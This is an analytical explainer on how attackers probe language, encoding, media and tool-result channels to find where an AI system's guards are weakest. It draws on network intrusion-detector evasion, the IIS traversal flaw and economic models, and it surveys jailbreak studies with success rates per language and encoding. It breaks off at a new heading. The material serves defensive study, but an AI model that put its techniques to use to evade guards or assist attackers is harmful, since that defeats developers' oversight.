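# How attackers find and exploit the weakest input channel of a guarded AI system

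## Guarded AI systems, their input channels and the weakest-link argument

A guarded AI system is a language model together with its developer's safeguards. The model answers questions, writes code and uses tools. Its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon, and has usually added one or more guards. A guard can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Most guards are classifiers, programs that sort text or images into classes such as harmful and harmless.

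A jailbreak is a way of making a request that gets the model to answer when these safeguards should make it refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early formal definition. The attacker starts with a prompt P that the model would refuse, submits a modified prompt P′, and succeeds if the reply is on topic for P.

An attacker can change the form of a request without changing its meaning. They can ask the same question in English or Swahili, type it or speak it, or put it inside a picture, and safeguards rarely work equally well on all of these forms. According to the weakest-link argument, a guarded system is about as safe as its worst-protected form of input, because the attacker chooses the form.

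### From request to reply

Suppose a student asks how household bleach works. An input guard first scores the question for harmfulness. If the score is below a threshold set by the developer, the question goes to the main model. The model may still refuse, because safety training trains it to turn down some kinds of request. If it answers, an output guard checks the answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output guard estimates how harmful the complete answer will be, although it has seen only the beginning. If an estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer. The input guard also blocks requests that try to set up a code that would make the answer meaningless to a guard that had not seen the question.

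*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists other safeguards that developers add: probes (small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity instead of its text), human reviewers, and controls on who may use the model.

A guard's miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but also blocks more harmless requests, such as a student's question about bleach, so developers cannot simply tighten the guard until no harmful request gets through.

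### The forms a request can take

An input channel is a form in which a request can reach the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists images, screenshots, audio, video frames, documents, tables and code among the inputs that can carry instructions.

| Input channel | A harmless example |
|---|---|
| Language | A question about train times in Swahili |
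| Encoding | A line of Morse code from a puzzle book |
| File format | A spreadsheet of household spending |
| Image | A photograph of a restaurant menu |
| Speech | A spoken request for a soup recipe |
| Video | A clip of a slipping bicycle chain |
| Source code | A short program with a question in a comment |
| Tool result | A weather page that the model fetches from the web |

Tool results are unusual because someone other than the user may have written them. A fetched page can contain instructions that the user never gave and never sees.

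Channels also combine, as in a photograph of a handwritten note in Turkish. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of models that accept both text and images, recommends testing languages and media together, because the two interact. Counting combinations makes the list of channels much longer than the one in the table. Ten languages, six media and five encodings give 300 combinations if all are possible, and few developers will have tested every one.

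Some guards cannot check certain input channels at all. In their survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) found that Guardrails AI could at the time check only text, not images or audio.

### Why protection is uneven

A coverage gap is a channel on which the model understands a harmful request but the guard often misses it. The usual explanation, which Wei and colleagues called "mismatched generalization", is that a model learns languages and formats from large, varied pretraining data, while its later safety training covers less. On some inputs, the model can therefore still follow instructions but does not refuse harmful ones.

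They tested this on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming (authorised attempts to break a system to find its faults). When asked plainly, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% of them and Claude v1.3 to none. When the requests were written in a standard text encoding, the figures rose to 34% and 38% with the most effective variant tried. Both models are long obsolete, so the results don't show how current systems would respond, but the explanation does not depend on these figures.

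This applies to guards as well. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) point out that the released prompts for guards that check AI agents' actions are in English, as are the benchmarks on which developers train and evaluate purpose-built guards. *CREST* (2025) presents a guard meant for 100 languages but trained on data in 13. Its developers grouped the languages and trained on one or two well-resourced languages from each group, expecting the training to transfer to the rest. That may work well, but the guard still has to be tested on the other 87 languages. Sharma and colleagues widened their training data by translating and paraphrasing it and by applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. This helps with the transformations they thought to include, but not necessarily with others.

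A guard's size matters because it runs on every request and adds computation. The guards of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to the computation needed for answering. The Frontier Model Forum notes that smaller monitoring models are cheaper to run but may be less accurate. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, a guard for the larger Llama 4 models that has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and fits on a single graphics processor. Although it is smaller than those models, it shares their tokenizer and image encoder, so guard and model split text and images in the same way.

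A small guard may not understand the input it checks. Wei and colleagues observed that a filter cannot flag a request written in an encoding it cannot decode, and concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, likewise says that a more capable system can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitor does not. Across the models in one of AISI's public competitions, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

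Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested how guards of different sizes handle translated instructions. They took 1,220 recorded agent steps, each labelled safe or unsafe, and translated only the user's instruction into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Everything else stayed identical, so any change in a guard's verdict came from the language of the instruction. Of the 19 guards, only some with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed significantly more attacks after translation. The largest increase in the miss rate was 7.4 percentage points, in Amharic. Guards built on frontier models, the most capable of their time, changed by about one point at most, while mid-sized open models tended to block more harmless steps instead. These gaps are modest, but the test may well understate the effect of translating the harmful content itself, because the action being judged stayed untranslated.

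This account alone does not identify a model's weakest channel, which is not always a low-resource language (one with little text available for training). *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of them, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, gave unsafe answers most often in English. The researchers checked whether the Grok models looked safer in languages such as Bengali and Javanese only because they had failed to understand the question, but incomprehension accounted for just 2.2% of Grok's responses. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports a repeat of an older multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference between high-resource and low-resource languages had shrunk to within one percentage point.

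So plain translation may no longer expose much of a gap in the main models of the largest developers. Mismatched training is still a reason to expect gaps somewhere, but both developers and attackers have to take measurements to find them.

### The average and the maximum

Write *m* for the miss rate on a channel, treating all the safeguards together as a single guard, the main model's own refusals included. (Whether several layers multiply the protection depends on whether they fail on the same requests.) Write *u* for the chance that the model understands a request that has got through and answers it usefully. This second number can fall short of 100% even on a channel that the model reads fairly well, since a disguise may cost it some of its ability. The attacker's yield on channel *c* is then

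*y*(*c*) = *m*(*c*) × *u*(*c*).

Ordinary safety statistics average the failure rates of all input channels, weighted by each channel's share of traffic. An attacker who knows the channels picks the one where attacks succeed most often.

A hypothetical system has eleven input channels. Nine together carry 99% of the traffic, and on each of them the guard misses 1% of harmful requests and the model can interpret every request. The tenth carries nearly all of the remaining 1%. On that channel, the guard misses 60% of harmful requests and the model can interpret 70% of requests. The eleventh is rarely used and has no guard, but the model can interpret only 5% of the requests sent through it.

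| Channel | Share of traffic | Miss rate | Comprehension | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine main channels | 99% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Tenth channel | 1% | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Eleventh channel | about 0% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

If harmful requests are spread across the channels in the same proportions as ordinary traffic, the average yield is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 42%, or about 1.4%. An attacker who uses only the weakest channel gets a yield of 42%, about thirty times the average.

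A developer could easily overlook this. In a test of 1,000 harmful requests drawn in proportion to traffic, ten would come through the tenth channel. The guard would miss about six of those and about ten of the other 990, so the developer could truthfully report that it stops more than 98% of harmful requests. If the developer then halved the miss rate on the nine main channels, the average yield would drop from 1.4% to 0.9%, but the attacker's would stay at 42%. Halving the miss rate on the tenth channel instead would lower the average only to 1.2%, but it would cut the attacker's yield to 21%.

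The eleventh channel is a poor choice for an attacker even though it has the worst guard. Wei and colleagues recorded a real case of this kind. GPT-4 refused only 22% of requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, against 66% in the text encoding, but the cipher also produced fewer harmful answers, 16% against 34%, because 62% of the replies were off topic or showed that the model had not understood. With the text encoding, 91% of replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, were off topic or showed the same lack of understanding, and 3% were harmful.

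Developers should not count on the main model's poor comprehension of a channel as a safeguard. If the next version of the model reads the eleventh channel as well as the tenth, the yield there rises from 5% to 70% even though the guard is unchanged.

### What a success rate counts

The yield is a kind of attack success rate. Researchers use that term for both the share of attempts that get a harmful answer and the share of target requests that get one after some number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these two rates can differ. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

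A published comparison of two jailbreak methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the method with the higher rate had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the other had one. Researchers who cited this comparison also put harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

This matters for the worked example because the 42% is ambiguous. If every request has a 42% chance of success on each try, six tries get an answer to 96% of requests. If 42% of requests always get through and the rest never do, repeating a request doesn't help. Repetition also helps on strong channels if tries are independent. With a 1% chance of success per try, 100 tries succeed at least once 63% of the time. An attacker with unlimited free attempts therefore hardly needs a weak channel to get a single answer.

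Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker needs more than one answer for a long project. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and extracts detailed, specific harmful information. AISI uses the term for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. Each study sets its own threshold for "most" and for "detailed", so counts of universal jailbreaks from different studies may not be comparable.

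Another model, acting as a judge, usually decides whether an answer was harmful. If an attack's true success rate is *a*, and the judge recognises a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures, then Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*). If the judge catches every success but wrongly flags 5% of the failures, a true rate of 1% is measured as about 6%. The same distortion can affect channels that the model barely understands, because judges sometimes mistake a confused, made-up reply for a success.

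### What it costs to find the gap

The argument so far assumes that the attacker already knows the yields, but in practice somebody has to search for them. If the search takes effort *S* and using the result takes each person effort *k*, then the average effort per person is *S*/*N* + *k* when *N* people share the finding.

AISI reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. On one system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known flaw. On another, released six months later, experts needed over seven hours to develop a new attack. If finding a flaw takes seven hours and using it takes ten minutes, one person working alone spends seven hours and ten minutes, while a hundred people who share the flaw spend an average of about fourteen minutes each. This is only an illustration, because the two times come from different systems, the later system had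 better safeguards, and a novice would be slower than AISI's experts at both tasks.

The weakest-link argument therefore needs three assumptions: search is cheap, findings can be reused, and probing goes unpunished.

In the worked example, an attacker can try each of the ten channels three times with only 30 requests. If the tries are independent, this gives an 80% chance of at least one success on the tenth channel. With 300 combinations of language, medium and encoding, three tries each take 900 requests. Finding a universal jailbreak takes even more, because the attacker has to confirm that the method works on many different questions.

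Reuse depends on how long the gap stays open. If the developer closes it after two people have used it, the search time averages three and a half hours per person. Sharing a method can also make the gap close sooner, since the developer will probably see a method that thousands of people use.

The Frontier Model Forum lists responses to misuse that range from blocking an answer to ending the session, sending the case to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, reporting it to law enforcement. AISI also mentions banning malicious users. In the 30-request search above, the guard blocks about 28 requests. If the attacker loses one account for every ten blocked requests, the search uses up roughly three accounts, which is a nuisance if accounts are free but an obstacle if each one requires proof of identity. An attacker who learns of the tenth channel from others avoids most of this risk, because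 the guard there blocks only four harmful requests in ten and doesn't detect the other six.

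## An earlier case: intrusion detectors that read traffic differently from the computers they protected

In the 1990s, many organisations watched their networks with intrusion detectors, programs that copy passing traffic and search it for signs of an attack. A detector usually runs on a separate machine, so it has to predict from the traffic alone how the computers it protects will handle that traffic. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) showed in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that an attacker could send traffic that looked harmless to the detector but reached the computer as an attack.

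### One stream, two readings

Computers exchange data in packets, small pieces that the receiver puts back in order. Packets can arrive late, damaged or twice, and the receiver has rules about which ones to keep. Most intrusion detectors of the time tried to rebuild the data in the same way and then searched it for fixed strings known from earlier attacks.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever it finds the word THIEF, and an attacker sends the word one letter per packet. In an insertion attack, the attacker adds a packet that the detector accepts and the computer discards. For example, the added packet might have a wrong checksum (a number used to detect damage), and only the computer verifies checksums. In an evasion attack, the attacker puts one of the letters in a packet that the computer accepts and the detector discards.

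| Attack | Letters sent | Detector's reading | Computer's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | T, H, X, I, E, F | THXIEF | THIEF |
| Evasion | T, H, I, E, F | THEF | THIEF |

The detector has to apply the same rules as the computer it protects, because attackers can use insertion if it is less strict and evasion if it is more strict. Sometimes that only means adding a missing check, such as verifying the checksum.

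A detector's task is harder when the computers it protects handle overlapping packets differently. If two packets overlapped and carried different data, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that had arrived first, while Linux in some cases overwrote it with the later data. Solaris 2.6 followed the Windows rule for fragments (the parts into which a network splits a large packet) and the Linux rule for the segments of a longer stream. A detector on a mixed network therefore needs to know which operating system will receive each packet.

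Ptacek and Newsham call a case ambiguous if the detector cannot draw an important conclusion about a packet without a second source of information. They list nine such ambiguities, some of which depend on the packet's route. For example, a packet may pass the detector but expire before it reaches the computer.

### What the tests found

Ptacek and Newsham tested three detectors and NFR, a monitoring toolkit that users could build a detector with. They imitated a known web server attack, which all four products recognised when it was sent normally, and then varied how the packets carried it. In almost all of the 27 tests, the receiving computer printed whatever it accepted, so the researchers knew what a correct detector would have read.

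| Product | Attack split into fragments | Data that the computer rejects | Attack in the packet that opens a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | Missed | Accepted in 3 of 3 tests | Detected |
| NetRanger | Missed | Accepted in 1 of 2 tests | Missed |
| SessionWall-3 | Missed | Accepted in 0 of 3 tests | Missed |
| NFR | Missed | Accepted in 3 of 3 tests | Detected |

None of the products detected the attack in any fragmentation test, although fragmentation is a normal part of internet traffic. A separate test confirmed that NFR could reassemble fragments, but it still failed to find the string in a stream that arrived in fragments, which shows that a decoder helps only if the check can use its output.

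SessionWall-3, the strictest of the four, rejected all the data it should have rejected in the three tests. But it missed the attack in the opening packet, which the more lenient RealSecure and NFR detected. Four products are too few to establish a pattern, but the results fit the argument that strictness removes one weakness and can create another.

Ptacek and Newsham warned against treating the number of failed tests as a score, because a single bug could cause many failures. They could test NetRanger only over the internet, through an organisation that already used it, so several of its results are missing. Even so, they concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade every system they examined.

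Some of the faults were so basic that Ptacek and Newsham doubted whether the vendors had tested their products thoroughly. Others would have been easy to overlook, because most packets arrive in order and without overlaps, and a detector can work well on everyday traffic for years. An attacker sends out-of-order or overlapping packets on purpose. The average and the maximum in the worked example of eleven channels differ for the same reason.

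### A path checked too early

In October 2000, a similar mismatch became known inside a single program, Microsoft's web server IIS. The server was supposed to let visitors reach only the files in its web folders. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000) reported that the server refused a plainly written path out of those folders but accepted the same path if the visitor encoded it with certain characters. Microsoft's *Patch Available for 'Web Server Folder Traversal' Vulnerability* (2000) warned that a visitor could use the flaw to change or delete data and run programs on the server.

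Rain Forest Puppy, the pseudonymous researcher who had reported the flaw to Microsoft, explained that the server seemed to decode the characters after checking the path, when it should have decoded them first. Weimer (2000) quoted this explanation in a reply on the Bugtraq security mailing list and added that the decoder was also at fault, because it accepted overlong versions of characters, which the encoding standard explicitly declares invalid. Correcting either fault would probably have stopped this attack, because decoding first would have let the server check the real path, and a stricter decoder would have rejected the disguised one.

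A patch that fixed the flaw was available before most people knew of it. Microsoft had released the patch in August for a different error, described in Microsoft's *Patch Available for 'File Permission Canonicalization' Vulnerability* (2000). Nsfocus Security Team (2000), also writing on Bugtraq, said it had found the flaw weeks before it became public. Shields (2001), in *Web Server Folder Traversal vulnerability*, dates the first public post to 10 October and says attackers were still using the flaw the following February.

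A faulty update for another IIS problem reopened the hole on some servers that already had the right patch, according to NT Compatible's *web server file request parsing patch 2a*. Microsoft announced this on 30 November and issued a corrected update.

### Decode first, then check

Canonicalisation, or normalisation, means converting input to one standard form. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls the IIS type of mistake "Validate Before Canonicalize". GCVE's *Incorrect Behavior Order*, a page in a vulnerability database, recommends decoding input into the application's internal form before checking it, and never decoding the same input twice. A second decoding can produce dangerous text that was still encoded during the check.

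Programmers still break this rule, although it is well known and OpenSSF's *Normalize/canonicalize strings before validating them* currently recommends it. GCVE lists 74 vulnerabilities of this kind. In one from July 2026, the login software Auth.js checked an email address before normalising its characters, so a look-alike of the @ sign could get past the check.

Conversion can also introduce errors. In another GCVE entry from 2026, the Caddy web server changed a path to lower case without allowing for a possible change in its length in bytes, so it could run the wrong file.

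### Checking every access

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) stated the principle of complete mediation before any of these products existed. The principle requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. IIS checked the text of every path, but the server could then open a different file from the one the text seemed to name, so IIS only appeared to meet this requirement.

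A second check, the operating system's file permissions, applied to the file itself. These permissions determined which accounts could read, change or run each file, however the visitor had written the path, and Microsoft notes that the flaw did not bypass them. The flaw was so serious largely because the default permissions let ordinary accounts run most operating system commands. The same attack could do much less on servers whose administrators had tightened the permissions.

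Another principle in the 1975 paper, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse any access that no rule allows, so that its designer does not have to foresee every disguise. Bailiff (2000), another contributor to the Bugtraq discussion, had long given web programmers the same advice, justifying it with a security example from the encoding standard.

Saltzer and Schroeder did not expect principles alone to make systems secure. They observed that even systems built with security as an important objective had design and implementation flaws that allowed users to get around the intended limits. At the time, there was no complete method for keeping such flaws out of large general-purpose systems.

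### Who has reason to strengthen the weakest link

Even when everyone knows where the weak point is, the people who could repair it may have little reason to do so. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed this problem in 1983 for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the analysis to computer systems whose reliability depends on several parties. He compares three cases, using a city wall as an illustration:

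- **Total effort:** safety depends on the strength of the whole wall, and so on the sum of the builders' efforts.
- **Weakest link:** safety depends on the height of the wall at its lowest point, and so on the smallest effort.
- **Best shot:** the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so safety depends on the greatest effort.

In Varian's model, party *i* makes an effort *xᵢ* at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit and receives a value *vᵢ* if the system works. If *P*(*F*) is the probability that it works, the party's expected payoff is

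*P*(*F*) × *vᵢ* − *cᵢ* × *xᵢ*.

For two parties, *F* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ in the total-effort case, the smaller effort in the weakest-link case, and the larger effort in the best-shot case.

When reliability depends on total effort, the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other contributes nothing. When it depends on the weakest link, neither party gains by exceeding the other's effort. Any level of effort that both parties match is then stable, from zero up to the most that the party with the lower ratio would choose. Varian takes the top of this range as the likely outcome because both parties prefer it, so the party with the lower ratio sets the reliability of the whole system.

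Suppose the probability that a system works is 1 − e^(−*F*), where *F* is effort, so each further unit of effort helps less than the one before. Company A gains 100 if the system works, company B gains 10, and a unit of effort costs either of them 5. Each company, deciding for itself, stops when the probability of failure has fallen to the cost of a unit of effort divided by its gain, which is 5% for A and 50% for B. If reliability depends on total effort, A makes all the effort and the system is 95% reliable. If it depends on the weakest link, meaning the lower of the two efforts, reliability is at most 50% and any effort A makes beyond B's level is wasted. The best level for the two companies together in that case would be about 91%.

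In Varian's model, adding parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable if their costs of effort differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost is very high. If all parties are identical, their number makes no difference.

Varian shows that a negligence rule can work. A court sets a standard of care, and a party pays only if it fell short of that standard. Making each party pay for the other's losses whenever the system fails does not generally solve the problem, because a weakest-link system needs effort from everyone, and a party that expects full compensation has no reason to make any.

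These results apply only partly to a guarded AI system. If one developer runs the model and all its guards, it suffers the whole loss from a weak channel and can shift spending to wherever protection is worst. Free riding becomes a risk when separate companies supply the model, the guard and the tools, or when separate teams are responsible only for their own channel. A company that adds a speech interface to someone else's model may lose little if people misuse the interface, so it may do little to protect it, and that weak protection could determine how safe the combined product is.

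Varian also models a contest between one attacker and one defender, whose outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If effort is less of a burden for the defender, relative to what each side has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter attacks. If it is less of a burden for the attacker, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacks continue. So the defender can succeed without being unbeatable, as long as attacking takes more effort than it is worth.

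### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison is closest for encodings and file formats. A guard that cannot decode a message the main model can read is like the detector in an evasion attack. Encodings and file formats also have written standards, so a developer can apply the rule of decoding first much as a web programmer does.

*Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) describes coverage gaps that resemble the mismatch between computer and detector. It adds that a request has one meaning, or a few if it is ambiguous, but infinitely many wordings. Unlike a file path, which can be reduced to one location on a disk, a question about bleach has no single standard wording. Translating it into English only produces one of many possible English versions, which the guard still has to judge.

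Developers also lack a specification of what their model can interpret. Ptacek and Newsham could read the source code of FreeBSD, the receiving computer's operating system, and list the places where it discards a packet. No such list exists for a language model, which was trained on examples and may interpret a phrasing its developer never considered.

A guard may interpret a request exactly as the model does and still make the wrong decision. Whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking and why, while whether a path leads out of a folder has a definite answer.

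One remedy from network security also works poorly for AI systems. Ptacek and Newsham suggested that a detector could at least warn of overlapping packets, since normal connections seldom contain them. But Swahili speakers normally ask questions in Swahili, so a guard that treated the language itself as suspicious would flag more of their harmless questions.

Guards can still be useful even though attackers can paraphrase a request endlessly. Goldstein and colleagues mention an earlier impossibility result for requests with equivalent meanings, but it holds only in the limit. A developer can't infer from the number of possible wordings what share of them gets past a guard, or how long an attacker needs to find one that does. A guard that responds to meaning could catch nearly all of them. Goldstein and colleagues recommend improving guards to keep pace with the models.

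AI developers also have an advantage over the makers of detectors. A detector worked from a copy of the traffic, so it could not reliably tell what the computer had accepted, and if it crashed, the traffic continued unchecked. An AI guard can hold a request back until it has checked it. Output guards and probes also offer the kind of second source of information that Ptacek and Newsham found missing. Like the file permissions in IIS, an output guard can work regardless of how the user wrote the request, if it can read the answer.

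A developer can also give the same input to the guard and the model and record how each interprets it, as Ptacek and Newsham did in 1998 with the detectors and the receiving computer. Earlier results no longer apply once the guard or the model changes, so the tests need to be repeated each time. The faulty IIS update is a reason to retest after every change to a guard.

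## The same request in another language, encoding or medium

The 1998 detector tests kept one attack fixed and varied the packets that carried it. Researchers test AI systems in a similar way, keeping the meaning of a request fixed and changing only its language, encoding or medium.

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, into twelve languages and sent each version to GPT-4 once. They translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand into those that engaged with the request, those that refused it and those that were unclear. The success rate is the share of the 520 requests with which GPT-4 engaged.

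| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.8% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

GPT-4 refused least often in Hmong, but Zulu was a much better channel for an attacker. In Zulu, 83% of requests were not refused, and 64% of those got a relevant answer. In Hmong, the figures were 95% and 30%. Many of the unclear replies only named the language of the request or translated it, and others misread the request, for example by taking a computer script for the script of a play.

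Yong and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose a different language for each request. They counted a request as answered if GPT-4 engaged with it in at least one of the four low-resource languages (Guarani, Hmong, Scots Gaelic and Zulu). By this measure, the success rate rose to 79.0%.

This last figure measures how often an attack succeeds when each request is tried in the language where GPT-4 is weakest for it. The average success rate over the four languages is only 35%, and even in Zulu, the weakest single language, it is 53%. The combined figure is higher than both because the weakest language was not the same for every request. If every request that succeeded in another language had also succeeded in Zulu, the combined figure would have been 53%. If success in one language had been unrelated to success in the others, it would have been 84%. The real figure is close to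 84%, so a refusal in one language was poor evidence that GPT-4 would refuse in another.

The number of attempts alone doesn't explain the result, although an attacker who tries four languages gets four chances and the English figure rests on one. Yong and colleagues did the same calculation for other groups of four languages and got 11.0% for high-resource languages (Arabic, Hindi, Italian and Mandarin) and 21.9% for mid-resource languages (Bengali, Hebrew, Thai and Ukrainian).

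The text encoding that had worked on GPT-4 in tests by Wei and colleagues succeeded on 0.2% of these requests. Yong and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had gained safeguards against it. If so, OpenAI had closed that channel, but attackers could still translate their requests with a service that anyone could use.

### Translated requests and later models

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested later models on the same 520 requests in ten languages. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to at most 0.8% of them in any language, and Claude Sonnet 4 to at most 1.5%. In Bengali, one of the few languages in both studies, the rate fell from 13% for GPT-4 to 0.8% for GPT-4o. Small open models did far worse. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 2% of the requests in English and 52% in Bengali.

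Zulu was not among the ten languages, but Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested it, along with Afrikaans, Swahili and Xhosa, in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*. They found that translating a single message had mostly stopped working on seven commercial models. Only DeepSeek-V3 had a success rate above 10%, with 17% in Zulu, or about eight of the 47 requests.

Results are less clear in tests with newer models and more African languages. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared English with seven African languages, using translations that native speakers had corrected and partly adapted to local settings. It added a third outcome, deflection, for replies that neither refuse nor answer the harmful request, usually because the model has not understood it.

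| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages | Refusals, English | Refusals, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly has a gap here, and Grok 4.3 has one in the opposite direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why the third outcome, deflection, matters. Its refusals fell by 22 percentage points, but its harmful answers barely changed because nearly all the missing refusals became deflections. *LSR* (2026) reports a large drop in refusals, from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages, but this doesn't measure how many of the unrefused requests got a useful answer. Akinode and colleagues also found that their automatic judge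 agreed less often with native speakers in the lower-resource languages, so small differences in the table may mean little.

Open models still vary widely in how well they resist translated requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), these attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in languages such as Albanian, Amharic and Bulgarian, but 21% of the time in Bulgarian against the larger Apertus-70B.

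Bad translation can also hide a gap, because the model is less likely to understand the request. Marx and Dunaiski found that longer conversations worked far better than single messages. In these conversations, attacks succeeded 46% of the time in machine-translated Xhosa and 49% in Zulu, against 73% in English. When native speakers took over, the rates rose to 58% and 62%, and they concluded that translation quality is the critical factor. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation quality, because the native speakers also adapted their approach to the model's replies. In English, where there was nothing to translate, people still raised the rate from 73% to 88%.

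A model may understand a harmful request in a language such as Swahili and still refuse it less often. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes models whose internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in languages where they seldom refused. The researchers took the internal signal behind refusals in high-resource languages and added it to the activity of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. This restored refusals in low-resource languages, though the languages with the fewest resources needed a stronger signal. On this account, the model has learned to recognise harm in those languages but not to act on it, so a probe of its internal activity could still detect harmful requests.

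Translation can also succeed often when combined with another attack, even where it rarely succeeds alone. Atil and colleagues added a published jailbreak prompt, already tuned to GPT-4o, to the 520 requests. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.2% to 11% in English and from 0.8% to 92.5% in Bengali. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's rate stayed at 0.2% in English but reached 52% in Chinese. Averaged over all six models, the safety ranking of languages roughly reversed when jailbreaks were added. Telugu, among the least safe languages for plain requests, became the safest under both jailbreak methods in the study, perhaps because the models were worse at following elaborate instructions in it.

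### Special characters and encodings

Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, changed the characters in harmful prompts without changing the language. The study altered ten prompts in fifteen ways, which fall into four families: invisible control characters, look-alike letters from other scripts, rearranged or broken-up words, and encodings. Seven open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters received more than 2,800 altered prompts in total. The study's success rate is the share of attempts that got a model to break its rules.

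| Model | Average of the four families | Weakest family | Success rate there |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 18.5% | Rearranged words | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 40.0% | Rearranged words | 66% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 58.0% | Encodings | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 64.0% | Rearranged words, encodings | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 78.0% | Control characters | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 78.5% | Look-alikes, rearranged words | 86% |
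| Mistral 7B | 85.5% | Look-alikes | 92% |

Size does not explain the spread, since the DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters resisted attacks better than the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The family that each model is weakest against also varies. In this sample, an attacker who used encodings on every model would succeed 66% of the time on average, compared with 75% for one who used the family each model was weakest against.

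Sarabamoun also measured how far the models share weaknesses. Across all pairs of models, the correlation between the attacks' success on one model and on the other averaged 0.43, where 0 means the results are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation was 0.72 for encodings but only 0.28 for rearranged words. An attacker who finds an encoding that works on one open model therefore has fair reason to try it on another, while success with rearranged words is a much poorer guide. For the same reason, a developer can learn only a limited amount from tests of somebody else's model.

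Ten prompts is a very small sample, however, and the published results don't include the unaltered prompts, so some of Mistral 7B's 85.5% may come from requests it would have answered anyway. The study also tested models without a separate guard, and altered spelling might confuse a guard more or less than it confuses the model.

### Searching at random

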